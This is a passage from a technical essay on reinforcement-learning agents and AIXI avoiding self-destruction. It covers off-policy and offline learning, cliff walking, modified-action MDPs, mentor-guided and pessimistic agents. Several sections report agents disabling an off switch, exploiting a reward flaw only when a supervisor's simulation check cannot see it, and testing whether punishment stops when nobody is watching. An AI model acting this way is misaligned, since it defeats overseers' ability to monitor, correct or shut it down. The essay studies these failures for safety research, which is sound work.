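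Alternatively, the agent may lose access to destruction. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacity, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself. They compare it with a psychiatric hospital that keeps pens away from patients. The term fits a robot stuck at the bottom of a pit, but destruction could also become inaccessible for better reasons. Engineers might put a cage around the press, or the robot might strengthen its body so that each attempt was only half as likely to kill it as the one before. In either case, the theorem would no longer imply that the press will destroy the robot, though the robot with the stronger body would not be incapacitated.

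AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it and doesn't support the claim that AIXI will destroy itself. AIXI may leave the anvil alone for ever. But the theorem does show that making AIXI asymptotically optimal, one obvious way to fix its separate failure to explore enough, would make Yudkowsky's prediction come true.

In 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still proposed exploration methods such as Thompson sampling to ease AIXI's lack of asymptotic optimality. These methods work for that purpose, but a designer who wants the agent to survive needs a goal other than asymptotic optimality.

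The designer could assume that the environment is forgiving, meaning that an agent can switch to the best policy late and still recover most of the value. Leike and colleagues use this assumption to obtain a stronger guarantee about regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. They show that, with a suitable discount function, Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero. A lethal cliff violates the assumption. Many environments in which every mistake is reversible also violate it if the discount factor is fixed, because recovery would have to become faster over time.

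The designer could also give up the guarantee and make the agent more cautious. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this with two levers. The lever that gives a reward more often may also be a trap. Two kinds of Bayesian agent, one that always takes the best-looking action and one that uses Thompson sampling, assign a probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and prepares for the worst case. When the Bayesian agents started with a badly mistaken belief that the world was mostly safe, both kinds pulled the trapped lever repeatedly and often met with catastrophe. The infra-Bayesian agent was more cautious. When the Bayesian agents' prior correctly described a mostly risky world, the one that always took the best-looking action did almost as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.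 In a relatively safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent lost considerably more reward than the Bayesian agents because of its caution.

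## Does off-policy learning in the ordinary sense solve it?

An agent can learn about actions it hasn't tried from what happened when others tried them. Reinforcement learners do this routinely, and most researchers mean this by off-policy learning. It can teach an agent about a lethal action that someone else has taken, but it gives no estimate for an action missing from the data. Q-learning, the best-known off-policy method, also makes AIXI's mistake about the drug, because it assumes that the agent will carry out the best action at every later step.

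### Estimating one policy from another's records

Suppose a behaviour policy $b$ has produced $n$ recorded histories, and a learner wants to know the value of a different policy $\pi$. The plain average of the recorded rewards estimates the value of $b$. To estimate the value of $\pi$, the learner can weight each history by how much more or less likely $\pi$ was to choose those actions:

$$\rho = \prod_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})}{b(a_k\mid h_{<k})}, \qquad \hat V^{\pi} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,G_i$$

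Here $m$ is the length of a history, $G_i$ is the reward collected in history $i$, and $\rho_i$ is that history's weight. The environment's probabilities also affect the chance of a history, but they are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio, so the learner can compute the weights without knowing how the environment works. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average if $b$ gives some probability to every action that $\pi$ might take, a condition known as coverage.

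Coverage alone doesn't make the estimate accurate. Suppose the delivery robot takes the south door at random once in 1,000 trips, each history is a single trip, and the south door gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The learner wants the value of always going south, which is 0.5. Each southern trip gets the weight $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$ and each northern trip gets 0. There is a 37% chance that a log of 1,000 trips includes no southern trips, in which case the estimate is 0. If the robot went south once and got the reward, the estimate is 1. If it went south twice and got the reward both times, the estimate is 2, which is more than any policy could earn.

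The typical error falls to 0.02 only after about 1.25 million trips, whereas a robot that always went south would need 625. Longer plans make this worse. If a plan requires going south twice in a row, each history that matches it gets a weight of 1,000,000. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and usually makes it much steadier, but it introduces some bias, and the estimate still depends on the few southern trips.

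If the behaviour policy never goes south, all the weights are 0. The formula then returns 0 whatever is behind the door, and the version that divides by the weights returns $0/0$, so neither result is evidence about the door. A learner could still guess from other doors, as the robot with twenty doors did, but the guess would come from its assumptions about how doors resemble each other.

### Records of someone else's destruction

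An agent can't learn what follows its death from its own history, but it can from a log of other agents. Of the 1,000 robots working at machines with a 10% risk of death per step, about 100 die at the first step, so anyone who read a log of that step would put the risk near 10%. But someone has to keep the log outside the robots. A log assembled from the memories of robots that came home would contain no deaths, so its reader would underestimate the risk, as the survivors do.

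The learner must also decide whether the log applies to it. The environment's probabilities cancel from the importance weights only if they are the same for the learner as for the machines in the log. If a press crushes tin robots with probability 0.2 and the learner is made of steel, the weights should include another factor to correct for the difference, which the log doesn't supply.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer presents the log as if the learner had taken the actions itself, which builds in the assumption that the learner's body works like the others. AIXI might instead receive the log as a series of pictures of other machines, and would have to work out how they relate to its own. Any number of recorded deaths is consistent with the exception discussed earlier, that anvils cut off the percepts of every machine except the one that supplies AIXI's own.

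If the designer's log joins several lives together, a learner that treats it as one long life will see each destruction followed by a new start in working order, and might conclude that destruction is temporary. To prevent this, the data must mark each death as an end, with no reward after it.

### Learning from a fixed set of data

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a log and can't act. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes this from off-policy learning in general, where the agent may still collect new data with a policy other than the one it is learning about. The offline learner can't kill itself during training, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it faces a different danger because it can't check its guesses about actions missing from the data.

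Suppose a well-documented action is worth 0.5 and ten undocumented ones are each worth 0.3. If a neural network estimates the ten with random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest estimate will average about 0.61, so a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will usually pick a bad one. An agent that could act would try that action and correct its estimate, but an offline learner keeps the error. According to *SMAC* (2026), the error grows because the learner uses the inflated estimate in its targets for the values of earlier actions, which steers the policy towards the overrated action. The economics survey reports that in a 2019 study, standard off-policy algorithms trained on a fixed data set did worse than the policy that had collected the data, even when that policy was mediocre.

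The usual remedy is pessimism. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, where a state is everything about the present situation that matters for the future. A pessimistic learner chooses by

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

where the penalty $\Gamma$ is large if the data contain few examples of $a$ in $s$. For example, let the penalty be $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ examples. A lever with an average of 0.5 over 400 pulls scores 0.45. A button with an average of 0.8 over 4 presses scores 0.3. Nobody has ever dropped the anvil, so it gets the lowest possible value, 0, and the learner pulls the lever. An optimistic learner, which adds the bonus instead of subtracting it, would start with the anvil. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why optimism suits agents that can explore: it sends them where they lack data. Offline, the same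 optimism selects an action about which the data say little, and no correction follows.

According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic learner is guaranteed to compete with any policy that the data cover well. Without pessimism, a learner needs enough data on every policy it might prefer. So if the best policy never drops an anvil, the pessimistic learner's log doesn't need to contain a dropped anvil. This is an advantage over the asymptotically optimal agents, which had to try everything. But if the best policy goes through a door that nobody has opened, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the pessimistic learner stays with the north door for ever. It makes the delivery robot's error by design, because it can't tell an unknown short cut from an unknown trap.

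*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts methods by the constraints that keep them close to the data. Some keep the new policy's action probabilities close to those of the old one. Others allow any action the old policy might have taken, however rarely, and the strictest estimate values using only actions in the data set. The paper rules out actions the old policy would never take, on the grounds that nobody can reliably assess their quality.

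More caution doesn't always give better results. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the strength of the penalty in conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method. At first, a stronger penalty reduced the share of actions far from the data and raised the success rate. Past a certain strength, success fell and the actions came no closer to the data. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) found that helpful and harmful departures from the data were about equally common with records of near-expert behaviour, but that moderate departures often improved performance with more varied records. The paper therefore proposes discouraging only harmful departures.

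Allowing a departure from the data because it looks promising is sensible when the departure is a slightly longer stride, because similar strides in the data suggest what will happen. The data contain nothing similar to dropping an anvil for the first time, so a learner that allows it because it looks promising is again relying on its prior.

### Q-learning and Sarsa at the edge of a cliff

So far, the difficulty has been that data about an action may not exist. Off-policy learning can also go wrong when the agent has tried everything many times. After an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it can revise its estimate $Q(s,a)$ by moving it part of the way towards a target. Two classic methods use different targets:

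$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

The $a'$ in Sarsa's target is the action that the agent actually takes next. The name lists what the method uses: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning's target uses the best next action instead, whichever action the agent takes. This makes Q-learning off-policy, since it can learn the value of acting optimally from the records of an agent that often explores. Both targets add up discounted rewards without the factor $1-\gamma$.

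Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task, implemented in Gymnasium as *Cliff Walking*, shows the difference. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting.

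The shortest route goes up one row, along the edge and down again. It takes 13 moves, for a return of −13. The route along the top row takes 17 moves and returns −17. But the agent explores: with probability 0.1 it picks one of the four directions at random, so at every step it has a probability of 0.025 of moving in any particular wrong direction. On the edge route, eleven squares lie next to the cliff, counting the start. The chance of passing all of them without a fall is

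$$0.975^{11}\approx 0.76$$

which works out at about 0.32 falls for every completed crossing. On the top route, only the start is next to the cliff, and there are about 0.026 falls per crossing. Leaving out the moves lost to other slips and to starting again, the average returns are

$$-13-32=-45\ \text{(edge)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -17-2.6\approx-20\ \text{(top)}$$

Q-learning learns the edge route, while Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid, so Sarsa collected more reward per episode in the original experiment. Q-learning learns exactly what the cliff does, and its value for the edge route, −13, would be correct if the agent never slipped. The error comes from leaving out the agent's slips. Sarsa's values include them because they are computed from the actions the agent actually took.

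Sutton and Barto note that if the exploration rate gradually fell to zero, both methods would end up on the edge route, and Q-learning's assumption would become true. But if a worn motor caused the slips instead, they would continue indefinitely.

The task is easier than the anvil problem because the agent survives its falls. Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the correct values only if the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often. If falls were fatal, an agent on the edge route with this exploration rate would have roughly a one in four chance of dying on its first crossing. Programmers avoid this by training the agent in a simulator they can restart, but that only helps if the simulator already includes the danger.

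Agents that explore less have much weaker guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards may depend on their policy as well as their actions. If a learner's value estimates become accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, then any policy it settles on can mix actions in a state only if those actions are equally good. Every policy that takes just one action in each state meets this condition automatically. The condition doesn't limit how much better an untaken action might be.

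### When something else replaces the agent's action

Random exploration is one way in which the executed action can differ from the one the agent preferred. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study the general case. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. To this they add a function

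$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Normally this is just the probability that $\pi$ gives to $a$. In a modified-action Markov decision process it can be anything. A supervisor may override the agent, a safety rule may block some actions, or damage may make the motors unreliable. The function can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states.

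In the ordinary model, maximising reward, solving Q-learning's equations and solving Sarsa's equations all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that they come apart when something modifies the actions:

- Methods that try out whole policies and keep the ones that earn the most, such as evolution strategies, aim at the best policy given the modifications.
- Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing modified the actions.
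- Sarsa has two versions. "Virtual Sarsa" draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy and converges to the same policy as Q-learning.
- "Empirical Sarsa" uses the next action that was executed. It allows for modifications at later steps but ignores the one at the present step. Its equations sometimes have no solution; if they have one, it converges.

The three convergence results also require every action to be executed infinitely often in every state. Random exploration doesn't ensure this, because the modification may block an action every time the agent selects it.

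Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since it values the agent's own current policy, yet it ignores modifications just as Q-learning does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) compared Q-learning and Sarsa and suggested that the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning explained the results. Langlois and Everitt's proofs show that whether a method ignores modifications depends on which next action it uses in its target.

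In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Aborting earns -3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation and forces the agent to abort if the policy exploits the flaw there. Each method was trained 100 times for 10 million steps, and all 100 runs of a given method produced the same policy. The last column follows from the rewards.

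| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (forced to abort) | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (forced to abort) | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit (forced to abort) | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning switched from the honest policy, which earns 1.8 on average, to one that earns −2.6. It never switched back because each forced abort lowered its estimate for aborting and left its estimate for exploiting unchanged. The few times the supervisor let an exploit through, it earned the expected 3. Evolution strategies did best by behaving well in the simulation and, in reality, exploiting the flaw in the reward. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here because the supervisor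 can tell from their failure that the reward is flawed.

A smaller experiment shows how Empirical Sarsa ignores a modification at the current step. Three actions give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment is most likely to execute the actions to which the policy gives the lowest probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always selected the action with reward 1, but the environment executed it only about 2% of the time, and their average reward was −0.46. Evolution strategies selected the best action with probability 0.02 and the worst with probability 0.65, so the environment executed the best action about 65% of the time. Their average reward was 0.55.

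### Whisky and the off switch

Two other tasks in the same paper, adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, come closer to the anvil problem. In one, the agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and can pass through a square with a bottle of whisky. Drinking it brings a small reward, but afterwards a random move replaces the agent's own 90% of the time, and most random moves lead away from the goal. In the other, a supervisor may stop the agent for good before it reaches the goal, unless the agent first takes a detour to disable its off switch.

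Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky and left the off switch alone. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky and disabled the switch. The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa is less certain than the others because individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate.

No method behaved well in both tasks. This is because a method that ignores modifications has no incentive to resist a supervisor but, as Langlois and Everitt note, also won't detect and avoid damage to itself. *Discovering Agents* (2022) observes that an agent that wants as much reward as possible is generally mistaken to ignore what it knows about such overrides.

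The whisky works like the drug in the earlier example, which gave a reward of 1 and then left a coin toss to choose between a lever that gave 0.8 and a button that gave nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$ as before, Q-learning would value the drug at $1+0.9\times 8=8.2$, which is AIXI's 0.82 without the factor $1-\gamma$. The drug's true value on this scale is 4.6. Taking the drug a thousand times wouldn't correct the estimate, because the lever still gives 0.8 whenever the coin selects it, and Q-learning computes the drug's value as if the agent will select the lever every time. AIXI could at least come to believe that the drug breaks its motors, but Q-learning can't represent that belief with this record of its actions.

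It would help if the log recorded the action that the agent chose, "lever", even when the coin selected the button. Choosing the lever after taking the drug would then give a reward of 0.8 only half the time, and Q-learning would learn the correct value of 4.6. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can use this method to make the modification of actions part of the environment, and so teach Q-learning to avoid the whisky. The designer has to decide separately for each kind of modification, since recording the chosen action in the off-switch task would teach the agent to disable the switch. The method also works only if the modification depends only on the state and what the policy does there. It would fail with the supervisor who runs the agent's policy in a simulation, because how the supervisor modifies a real action depends on what the agent would have done elsewhere.

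## Can an agent be warned before it destroys itself?

An agent can learn that something is deadly without dying. Its designers can lower its reward as it gets close to a danger, or give it a mentor who takes over when it is unsure. Both methods can keep an agent away from a lethal action it has never tried. But they rely on what the designers know or what the mentor does, so they protect the agent much less against dangers that are new to everyone.

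### Punishment and pain

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, takes up Hutter's suggestion that a person watch AIXI and control its reward with a button. The person lowers the reward a little when AIXI starts to lift the anvil and raises it when AIXI moves away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI doesn't need to understand death, as long as it expects low reward from whatever would kill it.

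Pain sensors could also warn the agent, without needing a person. Anyone who builds an approximation of AIXI has to decide where its reward comes from, so Wyeth suggests connecting sensors in the robot's body to the reward. Nobody then has to tell AIXI which object is its body. It can learn to avoid whatever sets off the sensors long before it learns what they are for.

Pain sensors should lower a positive reward rather than produce a negative one, because negative rewards can make death attractive to the agent. A robot might also smash a sensor to stop the pain, unless it receives the lowest reward whenever the sensor is silent.

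### The simplicity argument

Pain would be of little use to AIXI unless it also taught the agent about things that had not yet hurt it. One defender of AIXI argues that it would, because "damage to this body lowers reward" is a shorter hypothesis than a list of harmful things that leaves out the anvil.

Suppose a robot's reward has dropped near eight different hazards, including fire, acid and a press. One program contains the general rule, and another lists the eight hazards and predicts a reward for dropping the anvil. If the list takes 40 bits more than the rule, it has about a trillionth of the rule's weight. A third program contains the general rule with an exception for anvils. As with the twentieth door, a ten-bit exception leaves this program with 1/1024 of the rule's weight. If the rule predicts no reward after the anvil falls, dropping it is worth about 0.001, far less than pulling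 a lever that gives a reward of 0.5.

Pain also gives AIXI evidence that watching another machine can't. After seeing a twin destroyed, AIXI could still believe that anvils break every machine except its own. A burn damages its own machine, so a program that exempts this machine from all damage no longer fits the history.

A program can still make an exception for total destruction by predicting that reward falls as damage increases but recovers once the last circuit breaks. Bensinger compares this with the belief that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete brain damage frees it. Such a program needs extra code for the recovery, but nobody has shown how much.

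### Objections to punishment

Bensinger points out that an operator can punish AIXI for going near any cliff if its job is to cure cancer, but not if its job is to rescue mountain climbers. A rescue robot has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement can kill it without warning. AIXI's defenders correctly reply that every agent has this problem, but that also means punishment can't solve it.

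A small punishment may not outweigh a large hope. Take an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ that gets 0.5 per step. It gives weight 0.1 to the hypothesis that a jump off the cliff leads to a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise thinks that the jump is harmless but wastes a step. If an operator withholds all reward during the last $n$ steps to the edge, going there to jump is worth

$$0.99^{\,n}\times(0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.99\times 0.5)$$

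This falls below 0.5 at nine steps. If the agent gives the reward at the bottom a weight of 0.5, it takes 41 steps. Bensinger thinks the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could earn up to its horizon, and that AIXI might then act mainly to avoid it. Reward that falls towards the edge may also make AIXI doubt that there is any reward beyond it. This effect favours punishment, but the calculation leaves it out.

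AIXI may also learn when the operator punishes it instead of learning that the cliff is dangerous. If it sees a hand move towards the button before each punishment, it can infer that the cliff will be harmless when nobody is there. It may test this at the first opportunity by going near the edge alone, and no punishment will follow. Similarly, if AIXI expects its programmers to overlook an unfamiliar danger, it expects no punishment and has no reason to be careful. Pain sensors avoid the first problem because a fire sets them off whether or not anyone is watching.

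Bensinger objects to punishment in general because it changes AIXI's behaviour without correcting the belief behind it. Xia suggests going further and starting AIXI's life in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger replies that this false belief would have side effects. It might make AIXI afraid of other things, or AIXI might work out that its makers had put it in a hell chamber and that this had nothing to do with anvils.

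Xia answers that the fear matters more than the reason for it. That seems right for dangers the punishment covers, because AIXI chooses by expected reward, and a false hypothesis that predicts the right reward leads to the right choice. The argument is a poor defence of the button and of hell, which stop working once AIXI learns the truth about them. Pain sensors are less vulnerable to this problem, because the belief that damage to this body lowers reward is true.

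### People who cannot feel pain

Hutter compared AIXI to people who believed in immaterial souls and still looked after their bodies. In response, one reader told Wyeth that those people had felt pain whatever they believed, and asked what AIXI had instead. A second reader said that people who can't feel pain may poke themselves in the eye to see how others react, jump off a roof to impress friends, or walk on a damaged foot until the sores turn septic. Some go blind, lose limbs or die. The second reader concluded that human survival can't show that an agent could solve the anvil problem without a built-in signal like pain.

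Wyeth replied that neither he nor Hutter had been thinking of such people. He agreed that building in something like pain would be wise. Without it, engineers would have to keep AIXI from damaging itself until it knew enough to protect its hardware. But he expected a sufficiently intelligent agent with a single goal to avoid such injuries even without pain sensors, if its makers had first taught it about its hardware by tampering with it harmlessly.

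The medical cases weaken Hutter's comparison. They also suggest that Bensinger's remedy wouldn't be enough, since someone who feels no pain can know that their body is physical and that they can die.

### Mentee

A mentor can help where no sensor gives a warning, because the agent can watch someone stay away from the edge. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor, in response to their theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. It works as follows:

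1. Mentee starts with two sets of beliefs. One gives a weight to every computable environment, and the other gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following. Both include the truth, and both have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn.
2. It updates the weights of the environments after every step. It updates the weights of the mentor's possible policies only after steps at which the mentor chose the action.
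3. It calculates $G_{m,0}$, the information it expects to gain about the environment and the mentor together if the mentor acts for the next $m$ steps. $G_{m,k}$ is the same quantity as calculated $k$ steps earlier.
4. It defers to the mentor with probability
$$\sum_{m\ge1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Big\}$$
where $\eta$ is a constant.
5. If it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected value under its mixture, as AIXI would.

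The fractions $\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$ add up to at most 1, so the result is always a valid probability.

Mentee's rule is nearly the same as Inq's, and the terms for earlier steps serve the same purpose. But Inq considers what it could learn from its own most informative plan, which on the cliff is to jump, while Mentee considers only what it would learn from the mentor's probable actions. Once Mentee is nearly sure that the mentor won't jump, its uncertainty about what a jump would do adds almost nothing to the sum.

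With a fixed discount factor, two results hold with probability 1. The probability of deferring goes to zero, and Mentee's value is at least the mentor's in the limit:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big[V_\mu^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\text{mentor}}(h_{<t})\Big]\ge 0$$

Mentee's deferring to the mentor dies out, as Inq's exploration does, because there is only a finite amount to learn. Eventually Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, and its estimate of the value of the mentor's policy becomes accurate. On-policy convergence makes the estimate for its own policy accurate too. Since Mentee chooses the policy with the highest estimate, it can't keep doing worse than the mentor. It may do better, and the mentor doesn't have to be an expert.

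Like asymptotic optimality, however, the guarantee covers only what happens from Mentee's current position onward, so a Mentee that has already jumped off the cliff satisfies it. Mentee can jump even if the mentor never would, because it acts like AIXI whenever it isn't deferring. Cohen and colleagues claim only that its exploration is safe, and they acknowledge that poor generalisation may lead to its destruction at other times.

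### A grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every later step. Reward dispensers were equally common, lay at least five moves from the start, and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee had to learn this policy from a class of $15^{100}$ candidates, because the mentor could be choosing from any of 15 sets of directions in each of the 100 cells.

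On average over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which had no mentor and explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7% of steps, and its deferrals declined only slowly. Its approximate planning also made it slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

The agents' prior made this easier than the anvil problem. Every agent began by giving each cell an equal chance of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. On those odds, the average reward per step from ending up in an unknown cell is

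$$0.25\times0.75-0.25\times30\approx-7.3$$

Mentee therefore had good reason to avoid unknown cells when it acted for itself. The experiment didn't include an agent that acted like AIXI without a mentor, so it doesn't separate the mentor's effect from the prior's. The experiment also gave the mentor perfect knowledge of the traps.

### Delegating only when an action may be unsafe

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a bound on the agent's regret, so this guarantee does count falling into a trap as a failure.

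She begins with an example much like the two unlabelled switches, in which one of two actions leads to a trap and the agent doesn't know which. No algorithm can do well in both cases without help. But if the agent has an advisor who never enters the trap, it needs to delegate only once, because the advisor's choice shows which action is safe.

Kosoy's algorithm extends this to any finite number of hypotheses, each of which describes both the advisor and an environment with finitely many states and actions. The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, according to the hypotheses' current probabilities, and tries to follow the best policy for it. It discards hypotheses whose probability becomes very small. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

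The proof assumes that the advisor never takes an action that lowers the best reward attainable in the long run, and that it takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent can therefore approach the best possible value even if the advisor is quite inefficient. The bound on regret shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent's horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises about tenfold.

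AIXI has infinitely many hypotheses, so it can't use this result directly. The finite list also has to contain the true hypothesis, which means someone must already have thought of the danger or included it without noticing.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses, and environments that depend on the whole history. The agent collects world-models, most probable first, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

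On the cliff where staying yields 0.6, suppose the agent gives weight 0.7 to the hypothesis that jumping is rewarded and 0.3 to the hypothesis that jumping kills it. AIXI jumps. With $\beta=0.95$, the pessimist considers both hypotheses, so the worst-case value of jumping is 0 and the pessimist stays. With $\beta=0.6$, it considers only the first hypothesis and jumps.

The pessimist decides whether to defer to the mentor by sampling one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the pessimist's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of 0. As with Mentee, its value is at least the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

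Its safety guarantee concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as an anvil landing on the agent's processor. Let $\mu_E$ be a world that is identical to the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The dogmatic prior used the same device to keep AIXI on a bad policy, but here it keeps the agent from doing something unprecedented. Until $E$ happens, the two worlds give every percept the same probability, so the weight of $\mu_E$ remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the weight of $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ is always among the models the agent considers, and causing $E$ has a worst value of 0. The agent then does something else or defers. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

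$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w_\mu}$$

where $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of the true world. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent. A program does have to be able to recognise $E$ within certain limits on time and memory, and the agent's class has to include all worlds within related limits.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $c_E$ and $w_\mu$ are both 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world gains weight. If its weight reached 0.5, a $\beta$ of 99.9995% would be enough.

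Cohen and Hutter give an example in which an agent this cautious does better than its mentor instead of just copying it. The mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. For any value of $\beta$, the pessimist takes the better action more than half the time in the long run. They also argue informally that people often miss patterns their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimist could exploit these, though the argument is less encouraging for a 99.9995% pessimist.

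The theorem applies to helpful unprecedented actions as well as harmful ones. If the mentor has never taken the south door, a sufficiently pessimistic robot won't take it on its own initiative, whether it leads to a trap or a short cut.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent in the real world may never be in exactly the same state twice. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that an action that is safe in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. If a mentor has shown how to treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same treatment is probably right for a 3.1 mm spot. Before each action, their agent checks how close its current state is to one in which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if the distance is too great.

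Plaut and colleagues' guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so an early crash permanently counts against the agent. They note that Cohen and Hutter's guarantee about reward, like asymptotic optimality, doesn't count such errors. They prove that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both go to zero. Unlike Kosoy's agent, theirs isn't guaranteed to do better than a poor mentor.

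Over $T$ steps, the number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out constants, an agent would ask on 1% of 100 million steps if $n = 1$, and on about 43% if $n = 10$.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain. The agent experiments only when it can be sure a mistake wouldn't be catastrophic, which in practice means when the situation isn't too unfamiliar. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to start, and Plaut proves that no algorithm can make its average regret go to zero. Abstaining also has to be safe, which it may be for a delivery robot in a corridor but isn't for a car on a motorway.

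### What the mentor doesn't know

A mentor may avoid a danger without knowing about it. For example, an office worker may never have dropped an anvil on the server only because the office has no anvils. Cohen and colleagues think a mentor who can recognise dangerous actions should block them, since this interferes least with the agent. They designed Mentee for environments where some fatal sequences of actions are so complicated that the mentor would neither carry them out nor recognise them as dangerous.

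In that situation, the pessimist is the safest of these agents. Its guarantee requires only that the mentor doesn't cause the disaster, and the mentor's reason doesn't matter. Mentee may still take an action it has seen the mentor avoid a thousand times if its own model of the world predicts a high reward.

None of the agents is protected against a mentor who leads it into danger. For example, a person who has always walked safely in the rain may send a robot out in it and ruin its circuits. Kosoy's theorem assumes that the mentor never does this, and the pessimist's theorem explicitly exempts steps at which the mentor chooses the action. If a task requires something new, such as a rescue on an unfamiliar cliff, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will refuse or hand control to the mentor, who may know no more than it does.

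Cohen and colleagues compare mentoring with bringing up a child. Parents try to let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. By the time they stop supervising, the child's beliefs must be good enough for it to judge, for the rest of its life, which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

A mentor can also keep an agent from taking the drug that leaves its later choices to a coin toss. Mentee would take the drug, as AIXI does, whenever it wasn't deferring to its mentor. A sufficiently pessimistic agent whose mentor had never taken the drug would refuse it, because one of the worlds it considers gives no reward after the first dose. It would refuse a harmless processor upgrade for the same reason.

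## Can AIXI learn that its actions can be altered?

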